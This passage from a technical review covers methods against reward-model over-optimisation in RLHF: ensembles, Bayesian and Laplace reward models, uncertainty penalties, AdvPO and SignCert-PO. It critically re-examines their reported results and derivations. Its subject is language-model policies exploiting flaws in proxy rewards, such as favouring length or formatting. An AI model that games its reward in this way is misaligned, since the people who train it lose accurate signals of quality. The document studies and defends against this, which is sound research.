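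GPT-4 compared responses obtained using each ensemble's mean reward with those of a GPT-3 baseline. All the ensembles beat a single reward model. In best-of-n with 50 to 200 responses, ensembles of complete models and of adapters did best, and ensembles of separate heads gained less. In PPO, adapters again beat separate heads; three complete models didn't fit in memory. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, the policy trained with adapters scored 4.35 and the one trained with separate heads 4.20, with stated errors of 0.12 and 0.10. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward made no significant difference.

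The weaker result for separate heads is unsurprising because their mean is a single linear head, so any advantage over an ordinary reward model comes from how training shaped the weights and features. But the adapter ensemble was trained first on a noisier dataset and then on human preferences, and this order could explain part of its lead. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Ahmed and colleagues in which separate heads performed about as well as a full ensemble.

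These three studies date from 2023 and early 2024, and their proxy reward models had at most 7 billion parameters. In later work, Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, so that only one network has to be run. The two methods give identical results for heads on a common backbone but different results for whole networks. Yang and colleagues combined ensembles with Laplace-LoRA. Other researchers have tried to build the average into a single reward model. By 2026, ensembles had become a standard baseline in policy training.

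### Averaging over non-negative factors

The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (Duan et al., ICML 2026) computes the reward as θ · Φ and averages over both θ and Φ. For each response, the network outputs distributions over θ, a set of 1,024 latent factors that replace ordinary features. The weights Φ also have distributions, but they are the same for every response.

The latent factors are partly interpretable. One responded strongly to mishandled safety requests, including a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. The non-negative weights and a prior that favours small values can switch off misleading factors.

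The distributions of θ and Φ are independent given the response, so the average reward has a simple form:

E[θ · Φ] = E[θ] · E[Φ].

The published algorithm sets the scale of each Weibull distribution so that its mean stays within 1% of a fixed multiple of an ordinary layer's output. The posterior-mean reward is therefore almost exactly what a conventional network with non-negative features and weights would compute. Any benefit must come from the non-negative structure, from the prior, or from training on randomly sampled values of θ and Φ.

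The prior probably isn't the main cause. A standard variational method, which fits an approximate posterior by optimisation, gives full weight to the penalty for moving each response's factors away from the prior, but Duan and colleagues multiplied this penalty by 10⁻⁵. Reducing the multiplier to 10⁻⁶ still gave 72.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

The table gives accuracy after training on 40,000 comparisons with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

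| Reward model | Held-out comparisons | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| Mean of three Bradley–Terry models | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model | 74.2% | 72.5% |

The new model improved accuracy much more than the ensemble did. Its rewards also depended less on response length. On a set of comparisons in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, the responses it chose received higher gold rewards than those chosen by the ordinary model, which showed signs of over-optimisation.

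The evidence from policy training is weaker. The team trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The reported averages for the comparison policies don't match their eight individual scores, so the table uses averages recomputed from those scores.

| Policy | Before PPO | With the new reward model | Best of five other methods |
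|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.5% | 75.0% | 68.6% |
| OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B SFT | 62.1% | 62.3% | 63.9% |

For the second policy, four of the five other methods did better. For the first, almost all of the gain came from two benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and from 66.5% to 83.3% on RACE, a reading test. Preference training on 20,000 prompts is unlikely to have taught the policy that many new facts, so a change in how it formats answers is a more plausible explanation. None of these benchmarks directly measures over-optimisation.

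Human judgements suggest a real improvement in the first policy. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses and preferred the trained policy in 51% of judgements and the policy before PPO in 31%, with the rest tied. However, they did not compare it with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, which might have improved by a similar amount.

Duan and colleagues don't report results for a point-estimate version of their model, with the same non-negative layers but no sampling and no prior. That comparison would show how much the Bayesian part contributes.

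### Averaging over preference probabilities

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, February 2026) describes a reward model that averages over the probability that one response beats another. The model is designed to adapt to new preferences without retraining. A user places a few labelled comparisons in its input, and it then scores new responses by the standard those examples imply.

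For each response, the model outputs a utility u and a confidence score s. For a pair A and B, these define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, over the probability that A wins. Its mean is

μ = σ(u(A) − u(B)),

and the two confidence scores determine how narrow it is. With a utility difference of 1.5, the mean is 0.82 whether the standard deviation is 0.19 or 0.07. The averaged win probability is thus the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, and the spread has no effect on it. This differs from averaging σ(margin) over a normal posterior on the margin, which pulls uncertain probabilities towards one half.

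The prior does affect the mean, through training. The loss includes a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a uniform distribution over the win probability. Hong and colleagues prove that the best value of μ for a training pair is then

μ* = (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ).

With λ = 0.1 this is 0.92, equivalent to a margin of 2.4, whereas minimising the unpenalised loss would keep increasing the margin. This result concerns the ideal output for each training pair. It does not limit the utilities that the network extrapolates to unfamiliar responses a policy may find, although the paper presents it as a theoretical guarantee against reward-model over-optimisation.

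This team did compare a point-estimate version, a Bradley–Terry model trained with the same examples in its input, though only on how well the model follows those examples. They reversed a share of the labels in the examples and checked whether the model reversed its preferences in the same proportion. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two shares was

- 0.26 for the Bradley–Terry version,
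- 0.25 for the Beta distribution without the penalty,
- 0.14 with a fixed penalty,
- 0.10 with a penalty that weakens as the number of examples grows.

Replacing the point estimate with a distribution made almost no difference until the team added the prior.

For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues multiplied each response's utility by a positive transformation of its confidence score, rather than using μ or any other posterior mean. They describe this reward as heuristic. It depends on the arbitrary zero point of the utilities, a flaw the posterior lacks. If one response has utility 1 and transformed confidence 1, and another has utility 0.5 and transformed confidence 3, their rewards are 1 and 1.5, so the second ranks higher. Subtracting 2 from both utilities leaves every win probability unchanged, but the rewards become −1 and −4.5, so the first now ranks higher.

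The team used this reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on mathematics problems. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 37.2% before training to 53.8% with the new reward model at λ = 0.1 and 50.2% at λ = 0.5. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model gave 51.4%, and checking final answers against the correct ones gave 50.4%. The choice of λ mattered more than the choice between the two kinds of reward model. The Bradley–Terry model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama and the new model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the Bayesian training.

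## Subtracting the posterior's spread from the reward

Averaging over a Laplace posterior leaves the point estimate unchanged, so what the posterior adds is its spread. A developer can bring that spread into the reward by subtracting it. The two usual forms are

r − ks and r − ks²,

where r is the posterior-mean reward of a response, s is its posterior standard deviation and k sets the strength of the penalty.

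### How each penalty changes the choice

Suppose a policy produces three responses to one prompt. Response A resembles the training data and has r = 1 and s = 0.2. Response B resembles the data less, with r = 2 and s = 0.5. Response C is unlike anything in the data, with r = 3 and s = 2.

| Reward used | A | B | C | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | C |
| r − 0.5s | 0.90 | 1.75 | 2.00 | C |
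| r − s | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.00 | B |
| r − 4s | 0.20 | 0.00 | −5.00 | A |
| r − 0.5s² | 0.98 | 1.88 | 1.00 | B |
| r − s² | 0.96 | 1.75 | −1.00 | B |
| r − 4s² | 0.84 | 1.00 | −13.00 | B |

With the standard-deviation penalty, the selected response changes from C to B at k = 0.67 and from B to A at k = 3.3. With the variance penalty, the first change comes earlier, at k = 0.27, and the second later, at k = 4.8, because squaring enlarges spreads above 1 and shrinks those below 1. For very large k, both penalties select the response with the smallest s, whatever its reward.

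With the standard-deviation penalty, k determines the posterior probability that the true reward is below r − ks, which is 5% at k = 1.64. With the variance penalty, the appropriate k depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles s and quadruples s², so k must be halved to keep the same choices.

If every spread s is ten times too small, C still scores highest at k = 1 under both penalties, so the guard has no effect. Multiplying k by 10 for the standard-deviation penalty, or by 100 for the variance penalty, corrects this, but no value of k can correct an error that affects only some responses. For example, if the posterior gave C a spread of 0.2, C would have the highest reward and a spread no larger than A's, so it would score highest at every k.

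Uncertainty that all responses to a prompt share weakens the standard-deviation penalty. If an undetermined weight on the prompt's topic adds 9 to the variance of every response, the spreads of B and C become 3.04 and 3.61, and C now wins until k = 1.8. Under the variance penalty, C still stops winning at k = 0.27, because adding 9 to every variance doesn't change the differences between them. Computing s for the margin over a fixed reference response can remove the shared part for both penalties.

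The penalties also differ when a policy keeps moving in one direction during reinforcement learning. Suppose that at distance d the reward is ad and the spread is bd. Then r − ks equals (a − kb)d, which rises without limit if k is below a/b and falls from the start if k is above it. The variance penalty gives ad − kb²d², so for any positive k the penalised reward peaks at d = a/(2kb²) and falls beyond it, provided the posterior's spread grows with distance.

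### The direct test

Yang and colleagues ran the main direct test of these penalties on Laplace reward models, using the gold-and-proxy design. For the policy, they fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 instructions with responses. A 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of the policy's responses. They trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia proxy on those labels using rank-8 adapters, then used Laplace-LoRA to compute a variance for each reward.

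The team sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and ranked them by penalised reward, with k set to 1, 3, 5 or 10. They could then compute the expected gold reward of best-of-n for every n up to 12,500 without sampling again. If N responses are in order from lowest to highest, the response in position i is the best of a random subset of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2, the top response wins in three of the six subsets, the next in two and the third in one. At n = 12,500 only one subset exists, so the far end of each curve rests on one response per prompt. That end, at a KL divergence of 8.4, is where over-optimisation should be most visible.

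With the point estimate, gold reward rose and then started to fall at high KL divergence. Both penalties reduced this decline and performed about equally well, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance penalty at lower KL divergence. The penalties also subtracted more from the proxy reward as KL divergence grew, so the posterior gave wider spreads to the responses that a stronger search selected. Yang and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't state the size of the gain or the best k.

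The whole improvement came from the penalty, because the posterior-mean reward equals the point estimate here.

In further runs with k between 10 and 30, stronger penalties lowered performance, and it fell more with the standard-deviation penalty than with the variance penalty. That would happen if most spreads were below 1, where s² is smaller than s, but the team doesn't report the spreads. These values of k are too large to make much sense as degrees of caution. Even at k = 5, if the posterior were normal and correct, the true reward would fall below r − ks less than once in three million cases. A developer who finds that k = 5 or 10 works best should suspect that s is too small.

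The team trained the adapters without weight decay and did not compare the penalty against refitting the weights with the prior. Refitting might have prevented part of the fall without any penalty.

The team also combined the penalty with ensembles, fitting a Laplace posterior to each of several proxies. They averaged the m rewards and subtracted

(k/m) √(s₁² + … + s_m²),

or, for the variance penalty, (k/m²)(s₁² + … + s_m²). The plain ensemble mean clearly beat a single proxy, and adding the Laplace penalty improved on the ensemble mean.

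These formulas treat the members' errors as independent, although all members learned from the same preferences, and they leave out disagreement between members. In the earlier example, five reward models scored an unfamiliar response at 4, 0.5, −1, 1 and 0.5, a variance of 2.7 between members. If each member also has a Laplace variance of 1, the formula gives the response a variance of 0.2, whereas treating the five models as equally likely hypotheses gives 1 + 2.7 = 3.7. The reported gain came from a penalty that left out disagreement, the larger source of spread in this example, and the team did not compare it with the gain from penalising disagreement alone.

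### A claim about policy training

The conclusion of the July 2024 version says that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, where the method "achieves the highest gold reward without the application of KL penalty." Nothing else in the paper supports this. The results section and every figure that compares methods cover only best-of-n. The one figure about policy training shows an over-optimised run without a penalty. The appendix is supposed to give details of the reinforcement learning, but it gives settings only for fine-tuning and reward-model training.

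The February version makes no such claim. It compares the point estimate with the two penalties in best-of-n, includes no ensembles, and limits its conclusion to best-of-n. For single proxies, its figures show the same pattern as the later ones. It prints the KL formula with a plus sign instead of a minus, an error the July version corrects. If the team used the printed formula for the plots, the February curves are up to 2 units too far right, but their order is unaffected.

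The abstract on the workshop's page for the July version also mentions a benefit only in best-of-n sampling. The sentence about reinforcement learning may refer to an experiment the team left out. Without a published result, that sentence shouldn't count as evidence that a Laplace penalty protects a policy during training.

### Why penalise if the mean is already right?

If the posterior is correct, no penalty can raise the average true reward, and in the table choosing B instead of C would lower it by 1.0. Yang and colleagues found that penalised selection earned more gold reward, which is also evidence against their posterior. The point estimate was probably too high for responses with wide spreads.

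Subtracting ks fully corrects the reward if the reward model overestimates each response's reward by ks on average. If the average overestimate is one standard deviation, the expected true rewards of B and C are 1.5 and 1.0, and k = 1 correctly selects B. If it is half a standard deviation, they are 1.75 and 2.0, so k = 1 still selects B even though its expected true reward is 0.25 lower than C's.

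The reward model is likely to overestimate the reward of over-optimised responses because they often lie where a trend from the training pairs no longer holds. A symmetric posterior can't account for this bias. A developer could measure it by collecting new labels for responses from earlier over-optimised policies and fitting the average error against s. The slope would estimate k, at least for failures like those already seen.

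Aversion to risk can justify a penalty even when the posterior is correct. Suppose a reward of r is worth −e^(−r/τ), where a smaller τ means more aversion to risk. Averaging this value over a normal posterior ranks responses by

r − s²/(2τ),

which is the variance penalty with k = 1/(2τ).

Hahami and colleagues derive the same formula by letting an adversary distort the reward distribution and penalising the distortion. They set τ equal to β, the strength of the KL penalty, so that k needs no tuning. At β = 0.01 this gives k = 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used a variance coefficient of 0.1 when training policies against ensembles. Hahami and colleagues accept that τ and β need not be equal and suggest that a freely tuned k may make up for badly calibrated spreads. They also point out that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a relative error of about 71%, while the Laplace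 formula gives the variance of a last-layer posterior without sampling error.

Repeated selection increases the risk because the same weights score every response, so their errors don't average out across prompts. Suppose a policy learns to raise an unfamiliar feature by 3 in every response, and the weight on that feature has a standard deviation of 1. Uncertainty in that weight then gives the policy's average reward over 1,000 prompts a standard deviation of 3. If the errors were independent across prompts, it would be 0.09.

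A penalty can also limit the loss from a long search. Assume that every response's true reward lies within ks of r. Let y* be the truly best response and ŷ the one with the highest r − ks. The true reward of ŷ is at least

r(ŷ) − ks(ŷ) ≥ r(y*) − ks(y*),

and the right-hand side is at most 2ks(y*) below the true reward of y*. The possible loss depends only on how well the data cover the best response. Without the penalty, the bound is ks(y*) + ks(ŷ), and a strong search can find a ŷ with a very large spread.

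Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) prove a bound of this kind in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They apply the standard-deviation penalty to best-of-n with a linear reward head and allow for annotators who differ in reliability, which widens the estimated spread. The possible loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. They report that the penalty can improve on ordinary best-of-n with real language-model data.

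The assumption behind such bounds can require a large k when the reward head has many weights. For 12,500 fixed responses with normal errors, a k of about 4 or 5 is usually enough for all the intervals to hold at once. To cover every possible feature vector, k has to be roughly the square root of the number of weights, which is 64 for a head with 4,096 features. Liu, Lu and Sun keep the number of weights fixed in their theory and use three reward weights in their simulations. With k = 64, A would be chosen in the table under either penalty.

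An original, correct proof and a loop of repeated phrases can both lie far from the training pairs, and s alone doesn't distinguish them. A strong penalty therefore favours conventional answers and discards some of the best responses that a wide search finds. It also does little to correct errors that the training pairs support, such as a reward for length. In group-relative training, a penalty that is equal for all responses in a group cancels out, even if the whole group is far from the training pairs.

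### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Yang and colleagues' Laplace penalty with a larger reward model in 2025 or 2026. *RewardUQ* lists a few other Laplace reward models, including one by Cercola and colleagues, who use the posterior to choose which comparisons to label and don't subtract its spread from the reward. The available evidence on larger models comes from related penalties.

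The closest test of this penalty is in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024). One of its methods trains a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy with PPO and subtracts from the reward a spread computed from the last layer of a reward model of the same size. When GPT-4 and human labellers compared its responses with those of ordinary PPO, the penalised policy won 33.5% of comparisons and lost 27.0% on Anthropic's conversation data, and won 50% and lost 30% on Reddit summaries. It also beat a policy penalised for disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models.

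Their spread has the form √(hᵀM⁻¹h), where M sums hhᵀ over individual responses. The Laplace matrix H instead uses the difference in h between the two responses in a pair. A feature that always has the same value in both responses therefore adds to M but not to H, and the method treats its weight as well supported even though the preference data contain no evidence about it. The spread measures how familiar a response looks more than how well the preferences determine its reward, so the method's success supports a Laplace penalty only indirectly.

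In 2026, Ono and colleagues tested a penalty on the variance between three reward models and found mixed results. The table gives win rates against human-written references.

| Task and policy | Before training | No penalty | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
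| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

On AlpacaFarm, where ordinary training made the policies worse, the penalty prevented most of the damage, and the policies ended about where they had started. On the summaries, where training helped, the penalty reduced the gain, and the smallest policy ended worse than it had started. Four of the six penalised results come from a single run. The ensemble members were also smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, although larger members did not improve the result for Pythia 1B. The team chose every method's settings by gold win rate, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do.

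Other teams take the spread from different sources. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty from the covariance of features among the starting policy's responses, which requires no preference labels. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* compares each response's learned reward distribution with those of recent responses and subtracts a multiple of the resulting uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a separate uncertainty function on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and tests it in best-of-n on harder mathematics and general reasoning. All three change the reward in nearly the same way as r − ks, but none tests whether a Laplace posterior supplies the right s.

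Zhang, Ton and colleagues also object to penalising each response by its own spread. The penalty in effect assumes a different unfavourable set of weights for every response, although only one set can be true. They prove that this is more pessimistic than assuming a single unfavourable set for all responses.

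## Worst-case rewards during policy training

A cautious developer can train the policy to do well under the single head, among those the data allow, that is worst for the policy as a whole. AdvPO (adversarial policy optimisation), a training method by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, is based on this idea. SignCert-PO, by Ono and colleagues, takes a separate worst case for each response and uses it to judge whether the update for that response could point the wrong way. Both methods work during reinforcement learning and need only one reward model.

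### An ellipsoid of plausible heads

AdvPO starts from the trained head w₀ and considers every head w that satisfies

(w − w₀)ᵀM(w − w₀) ≤ b², where M = Σ hhᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over both responses of every training pair. These heads form an ellipsoid, which is narrow in directions where the training responses have large features and wide where their features are small. Within it, the reward of a response with features h differs from w₀ · h by at most

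b√(hᵀM⁻¹h).

The limit follows from writing v = M^(1/2)(w − w₀). The length of v is at most b, and the change in reward is v · M^(−1/2)h, which is largest when v and M^(−1/2)h point the same way.

If the Laplace matrix H replaced M, all heads on the ellipsoid's surface would have the same posterior density, and the limit would be b posterior standard deviations. The penalised reward r − ks is therefore a worst-case reward, the lowest that any head in the ellipsoid with b = k gives to that one response.

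M leaves out the factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) and, as noted earlier, counts features that never differ within a pair. The effect can be large. Suppose λ = 1 and each of 100 training pairs has one response with features (1, 3) and one with features (0, 3). Feature two never differs within a pair, so its weight keeps its prior standard deviation of 1 under the Laplace posterior. M gives a standard deviation of 0.03, because feature two is large in all 200 responses.

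A theorem in the AdvPO paper states that the true head lies in the ellipsoid with a chosen probability. Preference data can't support that claim in the example, because changing the weight on feature two doesn't change any predicted preference. The values of b used in practice are also too small for a confidence region. The experiments used b² = 1, 5, 10 and 15 with a reward head of 4,096 weights, but if M⁻¹ were the posterior covariance, the left-hand side of the inequality would average 4,096 for heads drawn from the posterior. b is best understood as a penalty strength, like k.

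### The max–min objective

AdvPO trains the policy to maximise the smallest value, over all heads w in the ellipsoid, of

E[w · h(x, y)] − E[w · h(x, y_ref)] − β × KL divergence,

where y is the policy's response and y_ref is a reference response to the same prompt. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of the reference responses. The first two terms are then w · g, and the worst head is

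w = w₀ − b M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

AdvPO scores every response with the same worst-case reward head and updates that head as the policy changes. Under this head, the policy's average advantage over the references is w₀ · g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

Suppose the trained head is (1, 0.3), where the 0.3 is left over from random initialisation, and M has an entry of 1 for feature two and no cross terms. If the policy has drifted from the references only in feature two, the worst head for b = 1 is (1, −0.7). Increasing feature two now lowers the reward, so training moves the policy back towards the references. With b = 0.2, the worst head is (1, 0.1), so increasing feature two still raises the reward, though by less than under the trained head, and the policy continues to drift.

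AdvPO uses one worst case shared by all responses, so it penalises only the movement they have in common. If half the responses move by +3 along an unfamiliar feature and half by −3, the average movement is zero and AdvPO applies no penalty, while a penalty on each response's own spread would penalise all of them. If every response moves by +3, the two penalties are equal. The proof that AdvPO is less pessimistic uses only the triangle inequality, by which the length of an average is at most the average of the lengths. A shared worst case suits the average reward, because errors in one weight cancel across responses that move in opposite directions, but it does not protect the individual users who receive the bad half of the responses.

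The vector g is the difference between the policy's average features and those of the reference responses. Features that every response to the prompts shares therefore cancel, and the penalty disappears when the two averages match. Without the references, g would be the policy's average feature vector, and the worst head would penalise the shared features. The references also pull the policy towards themselves, so their quality matters. Zhang and colleagues show that this pull is in a good direction if the references' average true reward is positive. The zero point of the reward is arbitrary, so in practice the references should be better than what the policy would otherwise produce. In their gold-and-proxy runs, Zhang and colleagues used the preferred response from each pair in the dataset as the reference.

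### AdvPO's results

In the gold-and-proxy runs, the policy and the proxy reward model were both 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, and the gold reward model had 13 billion parameters. The runs used no KL penalty, and 30% of the labels were randomly flipped. Under ordinary PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell on both datasets: Anthropic HH, which contains conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, which contains Reddit summaries. AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the policy close to its starting point.

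For the main comparison, the team trained the reward model on human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it gave a tie. The table gives the share of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent | HH: won | HH: lost | TL;DR: won | TL;DR: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
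| PPO | 31.0% | 20.0% | 75% | 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% | 25.0% | 55% | 39% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% | 30.5% | 74% | 17% |
| Penalty on each response's own spread | 36.0% | 24.5% | 67% | 30% |
| Variance penalty, three 3B reward models | 43.0% | 30.5% | 77% | 20% |

The second row isolates the effect of uncertainty, because both policies had the same references and only AdvPO used the ellipsoid. The gain is modest. With 200 test prompts from HH and 100 from TL;DR, AdvPO won 71 of 121 decided comparisons on HH and 55 of 94 on TL;DR. Either result alone could be chance. Together they give 126 wins in 215, and two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven a little over 1% of the time.

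On TL;DR, the references seem to account for most of AdvPO's lead over ordinary PPO, since removing them made AdvPO lose by 74% to 17%. The comparison with the per-response penalty doesn't show that a shared worst case is better, because only AdvPO had references. A fair test would compare the per-response penalty with AdvPO without references, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The per-response penalty's win over ordinary PPO, reported earlier, does isolate the effect of using uncertainty.

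The choice of checkpoint may also have favoured AdvPO. For PPO, the team kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which makes over-optimisation more likely. For AdvPO, they kept one where the reward was high and uncertainty wasn't continuing to rise. Some of the gain could therefore come from using uncertainty to decide when to stop, which a developer could also do with ordinary PPO. However, the team chose b by watching the proxy reward and the uncertainty, so tuning the method doesn't require a gold model.

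### How large a change flips an advantage

The sign of an advantage sets the direction of the update, so Ono and colleagues measure how far the reward head's weights would have to move to flip that sign.

Let h̄ be the average features of the group. The advantage is A = w₀ · (h − h̄), and changing the head by δ changes it by δ · (h − h̄). For a δ of given length, the change is largest when δ lies along h − h̄, and it then equals the length of δ times ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest δ that brings the advantage to zero therefore has length

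Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The paper calls Δ the certified sign-preservation radius. A response has a small radius if its advantage is small or if its features are far from the group's average.

SignCert-PO then allows any head within a distance ε of w₀ and takes the worst one for each response. For a positive advantage the worst head gives the lowest value, and for a negative advantage the highest. Either way, the size of the advantage falls by ε‖h − h̄‖, so the method multiplies each advantage by

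1 − ε/Δ.

If Δ is smaller than ε, this factor is negative and reverses the update. SignCert-PO doesn't clip the factor at zero. In each batch, it sets ε so that a chosen fraction q of the responses have a radius Δ below ε. The best q for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy was 0.4, so the method reversed the updates for about 40% of responses. This made responses slightly above their group's average less likely and responses slightly below it more likely. A penalty such as r − ks would instead lower the rewards of all uncertain responses, including those already below average.

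### Separate and shared worst cases

The next table shows a group of four responses under the head (1, 0), with ε = 0.2. Responses Q and R differ from the average mainly in feature two, which has zero weight in the head.

| Response | h − h̄ | Advantage | Radius | Own worst case | Shared worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Q | (0.5, 3) | 0.5 | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.4 |
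| R | (−0.5, −3) | −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.4 |
| S | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.00 | −0.80 | −0.8 |

The last column uses one worst head for the whole policy and no reference responses. Ono and colleagues prove that this head is w₀ moved by ε against the policy's average feature vector. If that vector points along feature one, the shared head is (0.8, 0) and every advantage shrinks by a fifth. Q's advantage shrinks by the same proportion as P's, even though a small change to the head could flip its sign. A shared worst case therefore applies the same correction to the head for all responses, however reliable the sign of each response's advantage is.

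How much this matters depends on the direction of the policy's average features. If they pointed along feature two, the shared head would be (1, −0.2). P and S would keep their advantages, and those of Q and R would become −0.1 and 0.1, much as with separate worst cases. AdvPO's references make this second situation more likely, because they direct the correction against the policy's drift. The proof covers a version with a round region and no references, so it doesn't establish that AdvPO has the same weakness.

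A simulation in the paper compares the two approaches on a choice among eight actions. The proxy head gives a weight of 1 to each of three sound features and 0.4 to each of three misleading ones, whose true weights are −0.1. Two actions use only the misleading features, in amounts large enough to earn the highest proxy rewards. Ordinary training settled on those two actions, the shared worst case helped somewhat, and SignCert-PO reached the highest true reward.

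The design of this simulation suits the method. The radius equals the norm of w₀ times the absolute cosine of the angle between w₀ and h − h̄. Responses therefore look robust when they differ from the group in directions that the head weights heavily, and the size of the difference doesn't affect the radius. In the simulation, the misleading features have low weights, so responses that differ mainly in those features have small radii. If a reward model gave response length one of its largest weights, a response that differed from the others only in being longer would have a large radius, and SignCert-PO would reinforce it.

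### The version that uses a posterior

The radius treats errors in every direction of the head as equally plausible. A Laplace posterior allows a more informative measure. Under it, the advantage is normally distributed around its ordinary value A, with standard deviation

s = √((h − h̄)ᵀH⁻¹(h − h̄)).

The sign is wrong if the true advantage lies on the other side of zero, which is z standard deviations from the mean, where

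z = |A| / s.

The posterior probability of a wrong sign is therefore Φ(−z). Ono and colleagues also show that z replaces Δ if the region of allowed heads is the ellipsoid (w − w₀)ᵀH(w − w₀) ≤ ε². The worst-case factor is then 1 − ε/z, which reduces the size of each advantage by ε standard deviations.

The two measures can rank responses in opposite orders. For example, two responses might each differ from their group's average by 1 in a single feature, with a different feature for each response. One feature differed in 10,000 training pairs, which established a small weight of 0.10. The other differed in only two pairs, and the preferred response had more of it both times, so with λ = 1 the MAP estimate of its weight is 0.67.

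| Pairs in which the feature differed | Weight | Posterior standard deviation | Radius Δ | z | Probability of a wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.0 | less than one in a million |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 21% |

SignCert-PO would give less weight to the first response, whose sign is almost certain, than to the second, whose sign has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The posterior version gives more weight to the first.

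Using the probability of a wrong sign instead of the worst case would also remove the reversed updates. A normal posterior puts at least half its probability on the same side of zero as its mean, so the sign is never more likely to be wrong than right. Multiplying each advantage by 1 − 2Φ(−z) would therefore never make the factor negative. The factor would be 0.58 for the second response and almost 0 for a response with z near 0. Reversing an update needs a reason beyond the posterior, such as the belief that the reward model errs in the policy's favour.

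Ono and colleagues derive z and the probability of a wrong sign in an appendix but report no experiment with either. A test would need little beyond their existing method. Their Pythia reward model has 2,048 features, so H has about 4 million entries. A developer would compute H once from the preference pairs and then replace ‖h − h̄‖ with s. Ono and colleagues didn't use H because it requires the reward model's training data, which developers who download a reward model often don't have.

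### SignCert-PO's results

The experiments used the gold-and-proxy design, with Dr.GRPO as the ordinary training method. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, developed one of the rival guards, BSPO, which uses no distribution over reward heads. To guard against unfamiliar text, BSPO gives the lowest possible value to tokens that rarely follow the preceding text in the reward model's training data, and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. Dai and colleagues found that their proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between responses without such rare tokens and on 58.1% between responses with them.

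The table gives win rates against human-written references at the end of training.

| Task and policy | Dr.GRPO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
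| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The variance penalty on an ensemble scored only 6.1% in the first row. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six rows. On AlpacaFarm it raised both policies' win rates, while Dr.GRPO lowered them. But on the summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO did no better than Dr.GRPO, and AdvPO did worse. The AdvPO and BSPO results come from Ono and colleagues' own implementations, because they found no public code, and several of these results come from single runs.

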